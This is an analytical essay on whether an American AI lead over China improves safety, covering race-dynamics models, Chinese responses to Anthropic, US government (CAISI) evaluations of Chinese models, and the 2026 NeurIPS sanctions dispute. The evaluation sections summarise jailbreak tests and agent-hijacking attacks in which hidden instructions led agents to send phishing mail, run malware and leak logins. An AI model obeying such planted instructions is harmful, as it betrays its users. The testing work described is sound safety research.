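Anthropic gave reasons for thinking that close competition harms safety, but no examples. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives a well-known formal version of the idea. A critic of Anthropic has cited the report against the company, though parts of it support each side.

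In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, since precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", so at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

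Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.4, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could overtake it by cutting its safety to just under 0.1. That gives the follower less than a 10% chance of success, but losing is worth nothing to it, so it takes the gamble. The leader foresees this and lowers its safety to 0.4, where the follower no longer gains by overtaking it. The chance of disaster is then 60%. At an enmity of 0.5, the follower minds losing less and is less willing to gamble, so the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8. In general, the leader's safety equals its margin divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

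| Leader's margin | Chance of disaster at enmity 0.5 | Chance of disaster at enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 20% |

In either column, a larger lead makes the outcome safer, as Anthropic says, but doubling the enmity cancels the benefit of doubling the lead. A policy that increases both the American lead and the enmity between the United States and China could therefore leave the danger unchanged. Nobody knows how to measure that enmity on this scale, and Anthropic does not discuss the harm from increasing it.

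In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that a large American lead produces safer outcomes. He quotes a different result from the model, about the number of competitors. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risks because they have little hope of winning carefully. An extra rival then makes every team somewhat more reckless, but also makes the eventual winner more likely to be strong enough to be careful.

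Whether extra competitors increase or reduce the danger depends on how much skill counts compared with risk-taking. If the most capable team possible has an edge no bigger than what a team gains by dropping every precaution, then at an enmity of 1 the chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five. If that edge is ten times bigger, the chance falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

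This is a weak answer to Anthropic, whose claim was about the gap between competitors, not their number. Chip controls would leave China in the contest but further behind. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams always add danger when teams know each other's capabilities. In practice, capabilities are only partly known, since anyone can test a released model but companies keep stronger ones to themselves. The finding that enmity adds danger is more damaging to Anthropic's argument, and the three researchers proposed reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. Their model doesn't include negotiations, so it bears only on whether a lead makes the leader more careful, not on whether it makes talks more likely.

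### What the leader does with the time

A lead improves safety only if the leader uses some of it to be cautious. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of alignment research, rises at a steady rate, slower than full-speed development. Once the leading firm's capability passes the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster, which stays the same or rises as that capability moves further above the threshold. In one possible strategy, the leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until safety research or the rival catches up. The follower always races.

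In this strategy, the leader uses up its lead by being careful. Anthropic wants a lead that is still growing in 2028, but in the model a leader cannot pause while its lead grows unless something else slows the follower. Export controls could slow the follower, which is a better argument for them than any in the May paper. But this argument requires the leader to slow down too, and in May Anthropic asked Washington to speed up the adoption of AI and did not ask American developers to slow down.

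Amodei supplied the missing step four months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI progress had accelerated sharply since the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, and that companies should slow down to let safety work keep up. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as an employee. Amodei next wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments to then seek coordination with authoritarian ones.

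His call for an agreement among companies in democracies shows that a lead over China would not end the competition between those companies. In Anthropic's own favourable scenario, a small number of developers share the frontier and all of them are American. They would still be close rivals, and a San Francisco company that fears losing customers to a local competitor would feel little less pressure because Chinese developers were two years behind.

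The American government's reaction to the essay is also discouraging. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, says that Trump played down the calls for a slowdown the next day, saying that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". At the start of October he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, though he also announced a voluntary accord with the heads of six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). These are one president's remarks, and he had agreed to a dialogue with Xi only days earlier. Still, he treated the lead as a reason not to slow down, and Anthropic's argument depends on the government doing the opposite.

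The two models also differ on whether rivals should know each other's strength. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this knowledge usually adds danger, because a leader who can see a close competitor cuts corners. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises Fudenberg and Koh as finding that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and respond. If the United States and China ever try to slow down together, their situation will be closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, and it will help if their researchers can tell each other what their systems can do.

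### Influence over Chinese developers

Anthropic's best evidence concerns Chinese safety practice. It says that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published tests of whether their models would help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also cites an American government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. In an independent assessment from April 2026, which Anthropic also cites, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused weapons-related requests far less often than American models did. Many Chinese developers also release open-weight models, whose safeguards anyone can remove.

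Anyone who takes these findings seriously has a reason to prefer that dangerous abilities appear first at companies that test for them. This is the strongest defence of the paper, and Anthropic could have taken it further. If American developers encounter a new danger a year or two before Chinese developers do and publish what they learn, Chinese developers can use that research before they build a system with the same problem, even without any dialogue. Amodei had already said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

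The figure of 3 in 13 is weaker as evidence of influence. It counts only developers that published their results, and others may have run tests and kept the results private. Ten of the thirteen also did not publish even though American developers were already ahead at the time. Anthropic could reply that a lead of a few months is too short to have much effect. But it did not explain how a longer lead would change what a developer in Hangzhou does, beyond saying that the United States would gain leverage.

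Amodei's June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* described one form of leverage, a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met its standards, and the coalition would try to make staying outside less and less attractive. He hoped the whole world would eventually join. The essay has no separate plan for safety talks with China in the meantime.

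Pressure of this kind can produce an agreement only if Beijing believes it will gain something by agreeing. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual deal. Like Anthropic, they believe in pressure, but they would use it for a different end. Amodei's September proposals were meant to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). If the lead is itself the goal, it is hard to see what Washington could offer to give up in a deal.

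Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute similarly told the Associated Press that each country wants to prevent the other from controlling a technology it depends on, and asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States was also restricting China's computing power. The writer Stefan Bauschard agreed with Amodei that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but wondered in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. Anthropic's favourable scenario assumes that the advantage would deter aggression, but China might equally spend more to catch up.

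A blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, offers some direct evidence of how a Chinese developer's staff see an American lead. Liu wrote it on 13 September, it went viral in China, and ChinaTalk's Irene Zhang translated parts of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026). In those excerpts, Liu invited readers to guess what society would look like if Anthropic controlled the most advanced AI forever, and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could be trusted to supply it to everyone openly and cheaply. Liu writes low-level code for running models and does not work on safety, and this is only one person's post. But Anthropic hopes to influence people at companies like DeepSeek, and Liu feared its lead. Liu also described continuing to work on systems that would make Liu's own skills obsolete because other companies would build them anyway, which fits Anthropic's claim that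 competition makes restraint difficult.

### Ding's objection about chips

Ding questioned seven of Anthropic's assumptions, beginning with two about how soon transformative AI will arrive and how fast it will spread. Amodei had written in January 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and Ding mocked the move to 2028. In research on earlier technologies such as electricity, Ding found that they took decades to spread through economies and armies. If AI takes ten years or more to have its main effects, the "limited window" in Anthropic's paper disappears, and the long-term drawbacks of chip controls matter more, including the risk that China may build a chip industry that no later control can reach. The acceleration that Amodei reported in September weakens Ding's mockery of the timeline. It weakens the argument about adoption less, because an army can be slow to reorganise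 around a system that improves very fast.

In a footnote, Ding welcomed Anthropic's wish for engagement with China but wrote that tighter chip controls would undermine it, especially if on-chip verification turns out to be useful. On-chip verification means building a mechanism into AI chips that lets an outside party check how they are used, for instance to confirm that nobody is training a model larger than a treaty allows. Ding did not explain the connection, but it is easy to infer. The United States and its allies could put such mechanisms into chips they sell to China, but not into chips that China designs and makes itself. Chinese buyers who have watched Washington use chips as a weapon would also be suspicious of any American device inside one. Ding allowed that the controls might be worth this drawback, but complained that Anthropic had not mentioned it.

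Chip controls have not prevented every kind of agreement. In November 2026, while Washington was strengthening a ban on Chinese companies, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Neither government explained how the agreement would work. A shared statement like this needs no inspection, so it can survive a dispute over chips. Ding's warning applies to agreements that each side would have to check, which would also require the most technical work between Chinese and American researchers.

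### The response in China

On 10 June the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily responded to Anthropic in an unsigned article, *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026). Its reporters called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" and complained that Anthropic had recommended tougher measures instead of dialogue and cooperation. They thought the real motives were commercial, and that Anthropic wanted to make Chinese models look derivative, get Washington to hinder its competitors and sell more abroad. They noted that Anthropic charged far more than DeepSeek and suggested that it cut its prices.

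Anthropic wrote in its introduction, its summary and a separate section that it supported engagement with China on AI safety, so the complaint about dialogue misdescribes the text. The reporters mentioned none of these passages, but they were more accurate about what Anthropic wanted done. It asked Washington for export controls, measures against distillation and export promotion. None of these requests involves dialogue, and neither does its conclusion. Anthropic named no forum, proposed no subject for talks and offered no money or staff.

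Ding disliked the paper at least as much as the state newspaper did, but noticed its passages on engagement and welcomed them. The newspaper may have left those passages out because they weakened its argument, rather than because hostile language obscured them. We cannot tell from one article whether Chinese safety researchers missed the offer, disbelieved it or never read the paper.

A similar exchange followed in September, when Amodei wrote in an essay that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China and that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger". This time Chinese critics addressed the offer. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told Global Times that Amodei contradicted himself by seeking both cooperation and restrictions. According to ABC News, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt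 global governance of AI, and said that all parties should work together.

In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser argued that it was unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had called it authoritarian and a grave danger. The adviser cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more reluctant to cooperate against a shared threat, but acknowledged that the study had not tested political leaders.

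### The agreement of the same week

The complaint about timing was understandable, because Anthropic published its paper in the same week that the American and Chinese governments agreed to open talks on AI. The two governments had been considering talks before the summit, so the decision was probably well advanced when the paper appeared. There is no sign that either delegation paid attention to it.

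A prominent American company published a paper of this kind, and the governments still agreed to talk. They did so when the American lead was, by Anthropic's estimate, several months rather than the 12 to 24 that the company wanted. This does not refute Anthropic, which said only that a large lead makes for the best prospects, but it weakens any suggestion that safety talks should wait for one.

A supporter of Anthropic could instead argue that seeing the American advantage may have made Beijing keener to talk. In April the company had released Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding software vulnerabilities, to selected partners. Anthropic quoted a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who compared it to a Gatling gun in the hands of an opponent while China was still sharpening swords. That explanation is possible, but a fear of accidents or the need for something to announce at a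 summit would also explain the agreement. A statement by Chinese officials that the American lead had changed their minds would be much better evidence than the timing.

The same sequence occurred in September. Within two weeks of Amodei's essay and the Foreign Ministry's reply, Trump and Xi agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). On both occasions the governments seem to have followed their own timetable. A Chinese scientist deciding whether to answer an email from Anthropic has no summit to prepare for, so the rhetoric might put them off more easily. Neither agreement is evidence of how that scientist would decide.

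## American government tests of Chinese models

Anthropic's most striking evidence about Chinese safety practice was the jailbreak test of a DeepSeek model by CAISI, the American government's testing centre. Some of CAISI's research would have been useful to any safety team at DeepSeek, but the US Commerce Secretary publicly presented it as a win over "adversary AI". If Chinese developers learned from it anyway, hostile language may do little to hinder the spread of safety knowledge through publication.

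### How the AI Safety Institute became CAISI

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The institute drafted voluntary guidelines and tested new models before release, sometimes with its British counterpart. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) described as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* lists CAISI's new tasks, which included the ordinary safety work of identifying AI abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. CAISI also had to assess the state of international AI competition and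 the adoption of foreign systems.

The centre has since changed its name again, probably because Donald Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the renamed centre's mission as evaluating American and "adversary" systems, looking for backdoors in the latter, and helping ensure "U.S. dominance of international SI standards". This mission does not forbid the centre's scientists from sharing findings with a laboratory in Shanghai, but they would struggle to use it to justify doing so.

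### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, which are sets of tasks scored in a fixed way. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results.

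Two of the tests concerned security. In the first, CAISI sent the models overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards. R1-0528 complied with 94% of the requests, while the American reference models complied with 8%. The second tested for hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow the hidden instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away their users' login details.

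CAISI found that R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, although V3.1 was newer. DeepSeek's engineers could use that result. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The engineers could do much less about this, because Chinese rules require public chatbots to respect the Party's line. Listing this finding alongside the security flaws made it easier for a Chinese reader to dismiss the whole evaluation as political.

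Lutnick called CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's models a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested only one Chinese company's models, so its results could not support a claim about foreign AI in general. Lutnick was presumably addressing American buyers. Downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

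The delay in publishing CAISI's test results probably hurt DeepSeek more than Lutnick's insult did. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former official who led AI diplomacy at the State Department recalls that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release in January 2025. The government then held the results for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. DeepSeek released both R1-0528 and V3.1 in the meantime. If CAISI had published the results in February, DeepSeek could have worked on the flaws before either release, even if Lutnick had still insulted the company.

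### Later evaluations

CAISI's later publications on Chinese models read more like laboratory reports.

| Model and date of publication | What CAISI tested | How it presented the result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Capability, cost, security, censorship, adoption | A minister's statement about "adversary AI" |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Capability, censorship, adoption | The best Chinese model so far, behind leading American ones |
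| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Capability, cost | About eight months behind the frontier, and good value |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Capability, hijacking, safeguards | "Mixed" on safeguards and security |
| Kimi K3, July 2026, with the British institute | Cyber capability, and whether safeguards prevented attacks | Well below the best models, with safeguards that did not stop it |

Some of these findings were unwelcome for companies selling American AI. In 2025, CAISI had reported that an American model could match DeepSeek's best for 35% less money. CAISI (2026) reported that by May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI had also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

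CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking still put some emphasis on politics. CAISI asked the model about sensitive subjects in four languages and found that it agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI published no jailbreak results for the model, so a safety researcher at Moonshot would have learned little about its safeguards from the evaluation.

The wording became cooler even though the mission still refers to adversaries and cabinet officials had not changed their tone. Lutnick, for example, used the Kimi K3 results to declare American dominance in AI. But his boast did not appear in the assessment itself, so Moonshot's engineers could read the findings without it.

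### Whether a Chinese team could repeat the tests

Anyone in China can download the models that CAISI tested, except the closed American ones. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights, ran them on its own cloud servers with the settings Z.ai recommends, and checked the set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. It ran some of the tests with Inspect.

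Most of the capability benchmarks are public, including ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University in which a model tries to turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. CAISI has not released its safety benchmarks, which include a hijacking test, 30 malicious cyber requests and sensitive questions about biology. A Chinese team can therefore check most of CAISI's capability results for GLM-5.2 but can't repeat its safety tests exactly.

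CAISI has a defensible reason for keeping the 30 requests private. If it published them, a developer could train a model to refuse those and little else. The V4 Pro evaluation shows why private tests are useful. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's benchmarks, some of which were private, it was closer to one released eight months earlier. DeepSeek may have picked benchmarks that favored its model, or its training data may have contained some of the public questions.

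A Chinese team could still run a similar test. CAISI took its 30 jailbreaks and 31 of its hijacking attacks from public sources, and it describes the kinds of request it used, such as requests to plan an attack or evade common defences. The team would have to write its own requests, and its percentages would not match CAISI's, but it could discover the same weakness.

Z.ai might also object to the comparison. CAISI tested GLM-5.2's downloaded weights without any filters that Z.ai runs on its own service, but tested the safeguards of the closed American models with their companies' filters on. The comparison fairly measures what a criminal could get from each developer, because a criminal can download GLM-5.2. It is a weaker measure of the safety of Z.ai's own service, and CAISI warned that tests of that service might give different results.

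### What Chinese developers did next

DeepSeek does not appear to have responded publicly to the September 2025 evaluation. CAISI's report on V4 Pro covered only capability and cost, so it cannot show whether DeepSeek had improved its safeguards in the seven months between the two evaluations.

CAISI published its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 17 July 2026, and the results were better than DeepSeek's. None of the public hijacking attacks succeeded, and the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten exploit-development tasks that CAISI set without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, though much more often than American ones. These mixed results do not fit the former State Department official's claim, published the next month, that Chinese safeguards are "consistently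 weak".

CAISI also noted that Z.ai had published no results on cyber capabilities, safeguards or agent security for GLM-5.2. When Z.ai released the next version, GLM-5.3, on 14 August, it published scores on two cyber benchmarks, including ExploitBench. It held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It also said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) cites a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying a release of weights.

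Within a month of an American assessment, the Chinese company Z.ai changed its safeguards, its release process and what it published. It did this while on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so neither the sanction nor the rhetoric about adversaries prevented it. This is the best sign that public criticism can spread safety knowledge without cooperation.

It is not proof, because Z.ai had other reasons. GLM-5.3 was much better at hacking than its predecessor, and a company with such a model might delay it without prompting from Washington. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview had also given Z.ai an example to follow. High scores on ExploitBench are also good advertising. Some of the changes were probably under way before July, since a month is a short time to plan them all. Z.ai's staff have not prominently credited CAISI with any of them.

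The new protections achieved little once the weights were public. Z.ai can screen requests and monitor use only on its own servers. People who download the model avoid both and can also remove its trained refusals. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques usually got past the model's safeguards in simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but anyone with the weights could check their results, and CAISI had published its own assessment of the model's cyber abilities twelve days earlier.

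The Z.ai and DeepSeek evaluations do not show that neutral wording works. Z.ai, which CAISI treated politely, made visible changes, and DeepSeek, which Lutnick insulted, did not. But they are different companies, the evaluations came almost ten months apart, and pressure to control cyber abilities had grown a great deal in between.

Chinese readers do see hostile American work on AI safety. In September 2026 a Chinese journal translated a report on the dangers of Chinese AI by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and the business site Huxiu republished it. The report urged the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release. In their preface, quoted in Huxiu's *US Hawks' Report Makes a Rare Admission of Losing on Two Fronts* (2026), the journal's editors called the report a product of "confrontation" thinking and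 said the threats it described served to lobby for the suppression of China. They told readers to approach it critically but still passed on its findings, including that DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on a virology test where the human average was 22.6%.

### Tests as grounds for restrictions

Chinese developers may care more about how Washington uses the test results than about its tone. The former State Department official wants published tests to support rules barring American companies from hosting some Chinese models. The official argues that a ban without evidence would look arbitrary, and that joint testing with allies would make restrictions harder for Beijing to dismiss as protectionism.

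A developer who expects this has less reason to tell an American tester about a weakness. The proposal could also encourage Chinese companies to improve their safeguards, because any model that passed the tests would count as safe, wherever it came from, and passing would bring in customers. But the same official also wants the United States to "degrade" China's AI developers through tighter export controls, which weakens this incentive because a company that passed every test would still have trouble buying chips.

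### The international network of institutes

An international network of government testing bodies has ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its first joint test, on Meta's Llama 3.1, was partly meant to find out why different laboratories get different scores for the same model. Such work makes results easier to compare and reveals few secrets. Llama 3.1 is an open-weight model, so a Chinese laboratory could have run the same test, but it would have missed the discussion of why the scores differed.

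The members later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name dropped "safety", as the new names of the American and British institutes had. The network has since published a list of key practices and open questions in measurement, which NIST announced. Chinese evaluators can read the public list, but they had no part in writing it.

China has never been a member, and the founding governments do not seem to have given a public reason. At first there was a practical reason, since China had no single body to send, but that changed when CnAISDA was launched in February 2025. Governments might reasonably worry about discussing weapons tests in front of Chinese officials, but they could hold those discussions separately. The former State Department official would extend joint assessments to bodies in India, Israel, the Netherlands, Poland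 and Taiwan, and does not suggest approaching Beijing. Including Taiwan would make it even harder for China to take part.

American rhetoric may have helped make China's exclusion seem natural but did not directly cause it, because exclusion is a decision about membership. Officials who have spent years describing China as the opponent would find it awkward to propose giving it a seat, although no record of such a conversation is public.

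For now, members work on Chinese models without Chinese colleagues. Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get a separate published assessment from the British institute, whose earlier publications had covered American systems. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model's release. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never ran arbitrary code on its target, which the strongest models did in an average of 20 of 41 tasks. It completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The institutes could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. A little contact with Moonshot might have solved this problem.

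Japan's institute published its own evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October, with a detailed report, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *China's Open AI GLM-5.3 Has Over Twice Its Predecessor's Attack-Code Ability* (2026). A Chinese developer who distrusts the American government can compare this evaluation with the American one, although Japan is hardly neutral. Chinese institutes also run their own evaluations.

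### What rivals can safely share

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and favours what he calls "safety in parallel", gives the example of a method that adds 25% to a model's safety and 2% to its capability. If an American laboratory that already uses such a method published it, Chinese developers would become slightly more competitive and much less likely to cause an accident or arm a criminal, whose victims might well be American. Most people would accept that exchange, but a government that wanted to stay ahead would refuse it if the percentages were reversed.

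In practice, nobody can measure a method's effects that precisely. GLM-5.2 refused nearly every openly malicious request but no exploit tasks, so a method could make it 25% better at refusing malicious requests and no better at refusing exploit tasks. The gain in capability is also hard to predict before a rival has tried the method. Sheehan's example is more useful as a reminder that a small gain for the rival should not by itself decide whether to share the method.

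Bucknall and colleagues count evaluations among the harder areas for cooperation, but the dangers they describe apply much more to some parts of an evaluation than to others.

| What one side could share | How it helps the other side's safety work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, with a description of the weakness | Shows the developer what to fix | Attackers learn which model to choose |
| Statistical methods and test settings | Makes results comparable | Almost none |
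| Jailbreaks that are already public | Lets the developer test again after a repair | Small, since attackers have them too |
| New jailbreaks, or software that finds them | Reveals holes nobody has closed | They may also work on the sharer's own models |
| Exploit tasks with automatic scoring | Measures a dangerous ability | A developer can train on them and build a better hacker |
| Weapons questions with correct answers | Shows whether a model's help would work | The answers are themselves the secret |

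CAISI's statistical method is an example of knowledge that it can share at almost no risk, because using the method doesn't make any model more capable. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)). When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. CAISI estimates abilities and difficulties from the record of successes and failures, then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro would solve half the time. CAISI published the formula along with the V4 Pro results, so Chinese laboratories can use it too.

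Even tests on biology need not involve the most dangerous information. CAISI's private benchmark measures whether a model answers a sensitive question and in how much detail, without checking whether the answer is correct. Two rival institutes could therefore agree on how to grade refusals, each write its own questions, and exchange only the percentages, keeping the questions private. Each would have to trust the other's figures or check them by testing models that both could download.

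## The 2026 NeurIPS sanctions clause and the Chinese boycott

Test methods like these spread mostly through conferences and journals. One of the largest conferences is the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). In March 2026 its organisers published a rule that appeared to bar authors from Huawei, SenseTime and dozens of other Chinese organisations. The organisers withdrew the rule four days later, but by then two of China's leading scientific bodies had moved to keep Chinese researchers away from the conference. The organisers had said nothing against China, so the dispute helps to separate the effect of a rule from the effect of rhetoric.

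### From the handbook to the apology

On 23 March the NeurIPS Foundation, a California non-profit, released its handbook for authors and reviewers. The foundation said it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned entities, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). It identified these entities by linking to a search tool from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that administers sanctions. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) explains that this tool covers far more restrictions than NeurIPS has to follow. NeurIPS had previously refused papers only from organisations on the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (the SDN list), with which Americans may not do business, Eduardo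 Baptista of Reuters reported.

Rachel Cheung of The Wire China thought the new rule also covered collaborators of listed organisations. On that reading, a university scientist with one co-author at Huawei would have had to submit the paper elsewhere.

The China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's main society for computer scientists, responded on 25 March. In a statement reprinted by the news site Huanqiu, it said that NeurIPS had politicised academic exchange and called on all Chinese computer scientists to stop reviewing for the conference and submitting papers to it. It said it would remove NeurIPS from its catalogue of recommended conferences, which Chinese universities use to assess and promote staff, if the conference did not promptly correct its mistake. *NeurIPS reverses policy excluding US sanctioned entities after boycott calls* names two other societies that called for a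 boycott, the Chinese Association of Automation and the China Society of Image and Graphics.

Some of the anger came from outside China. On 26 March, Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced that she would not review papers for NeurIPS that year. She had no ties to any listed institution or sanctioned country, but thought the policy was absurd and unfair.

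On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the umbrella body for China's scientific societies, announced in its *Statement* (2026) that it would accept no more applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026. It would also stop recognising papers from that year's conference as representative achievements when scientists applied for its projects. The one exception was for the academic influence of papers that the relevant Chinese society had evaluated itself. Tang (2026) reported in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* that CAST used harsher language elsewhere that day, accusing NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange.

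Soon afterwards NeurIPS announced on X that it had published the restriction by mistake and that only the SDN list applied. In a notice on its website, NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, apologised for the alarm, and said the corrected policy was consistent with that of other international conferences.

The boycott probably sped up the reversal. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an analysis written the next day for people who work in AI, argued that China had leverage. In 2025, 21,921 technical reviewers handled 21,575 submissions (NeurIPS, 2025), or about one reviewer for each paper, so the organisers would have been in difficulty within weeks if large numbers of Chinese scientists had refused to review. But if the link really was an error, the organisers would presumably have corrected it anyway once somebody pointed it out.

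CAST did not relent after the apology. Cheung reported in April that it still would not count NeurIPS 2026 papers as achievements.

### Which companies were on which list

Press accounts of the dispute often called companies "US-sanctioned" as though there were only one sanctions list. An AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's article wrongly identified Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii, Hikvision and the chipmaker SMIC as being on the SDN list. They were on other lists, which had much narrower effects.

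| American list | Kept by | Main effect | Huawei and SenseTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) | Treasury | Americans may not do business with those named | Not listed |
| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies | Treasury | Americans may not buy or sell the companies' securities | Listed since 2021 |
| Entity List | Commerce Department | Suppliers need a licence to export American technology to those named | Listed since 2019 |

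OFAC's search tool returns names from both Treasury lists. An author who searched for "Huawei" and found it could reasonably have concluded that NeurIPS had banned the company, even though the restriction behind that result applied to investors. Cheung found Megvii and CloudWalk, two makers of facial recognition software, in the database for the same reason. The correction of 27 March would not have helped these companies if they had been on the SDN list.

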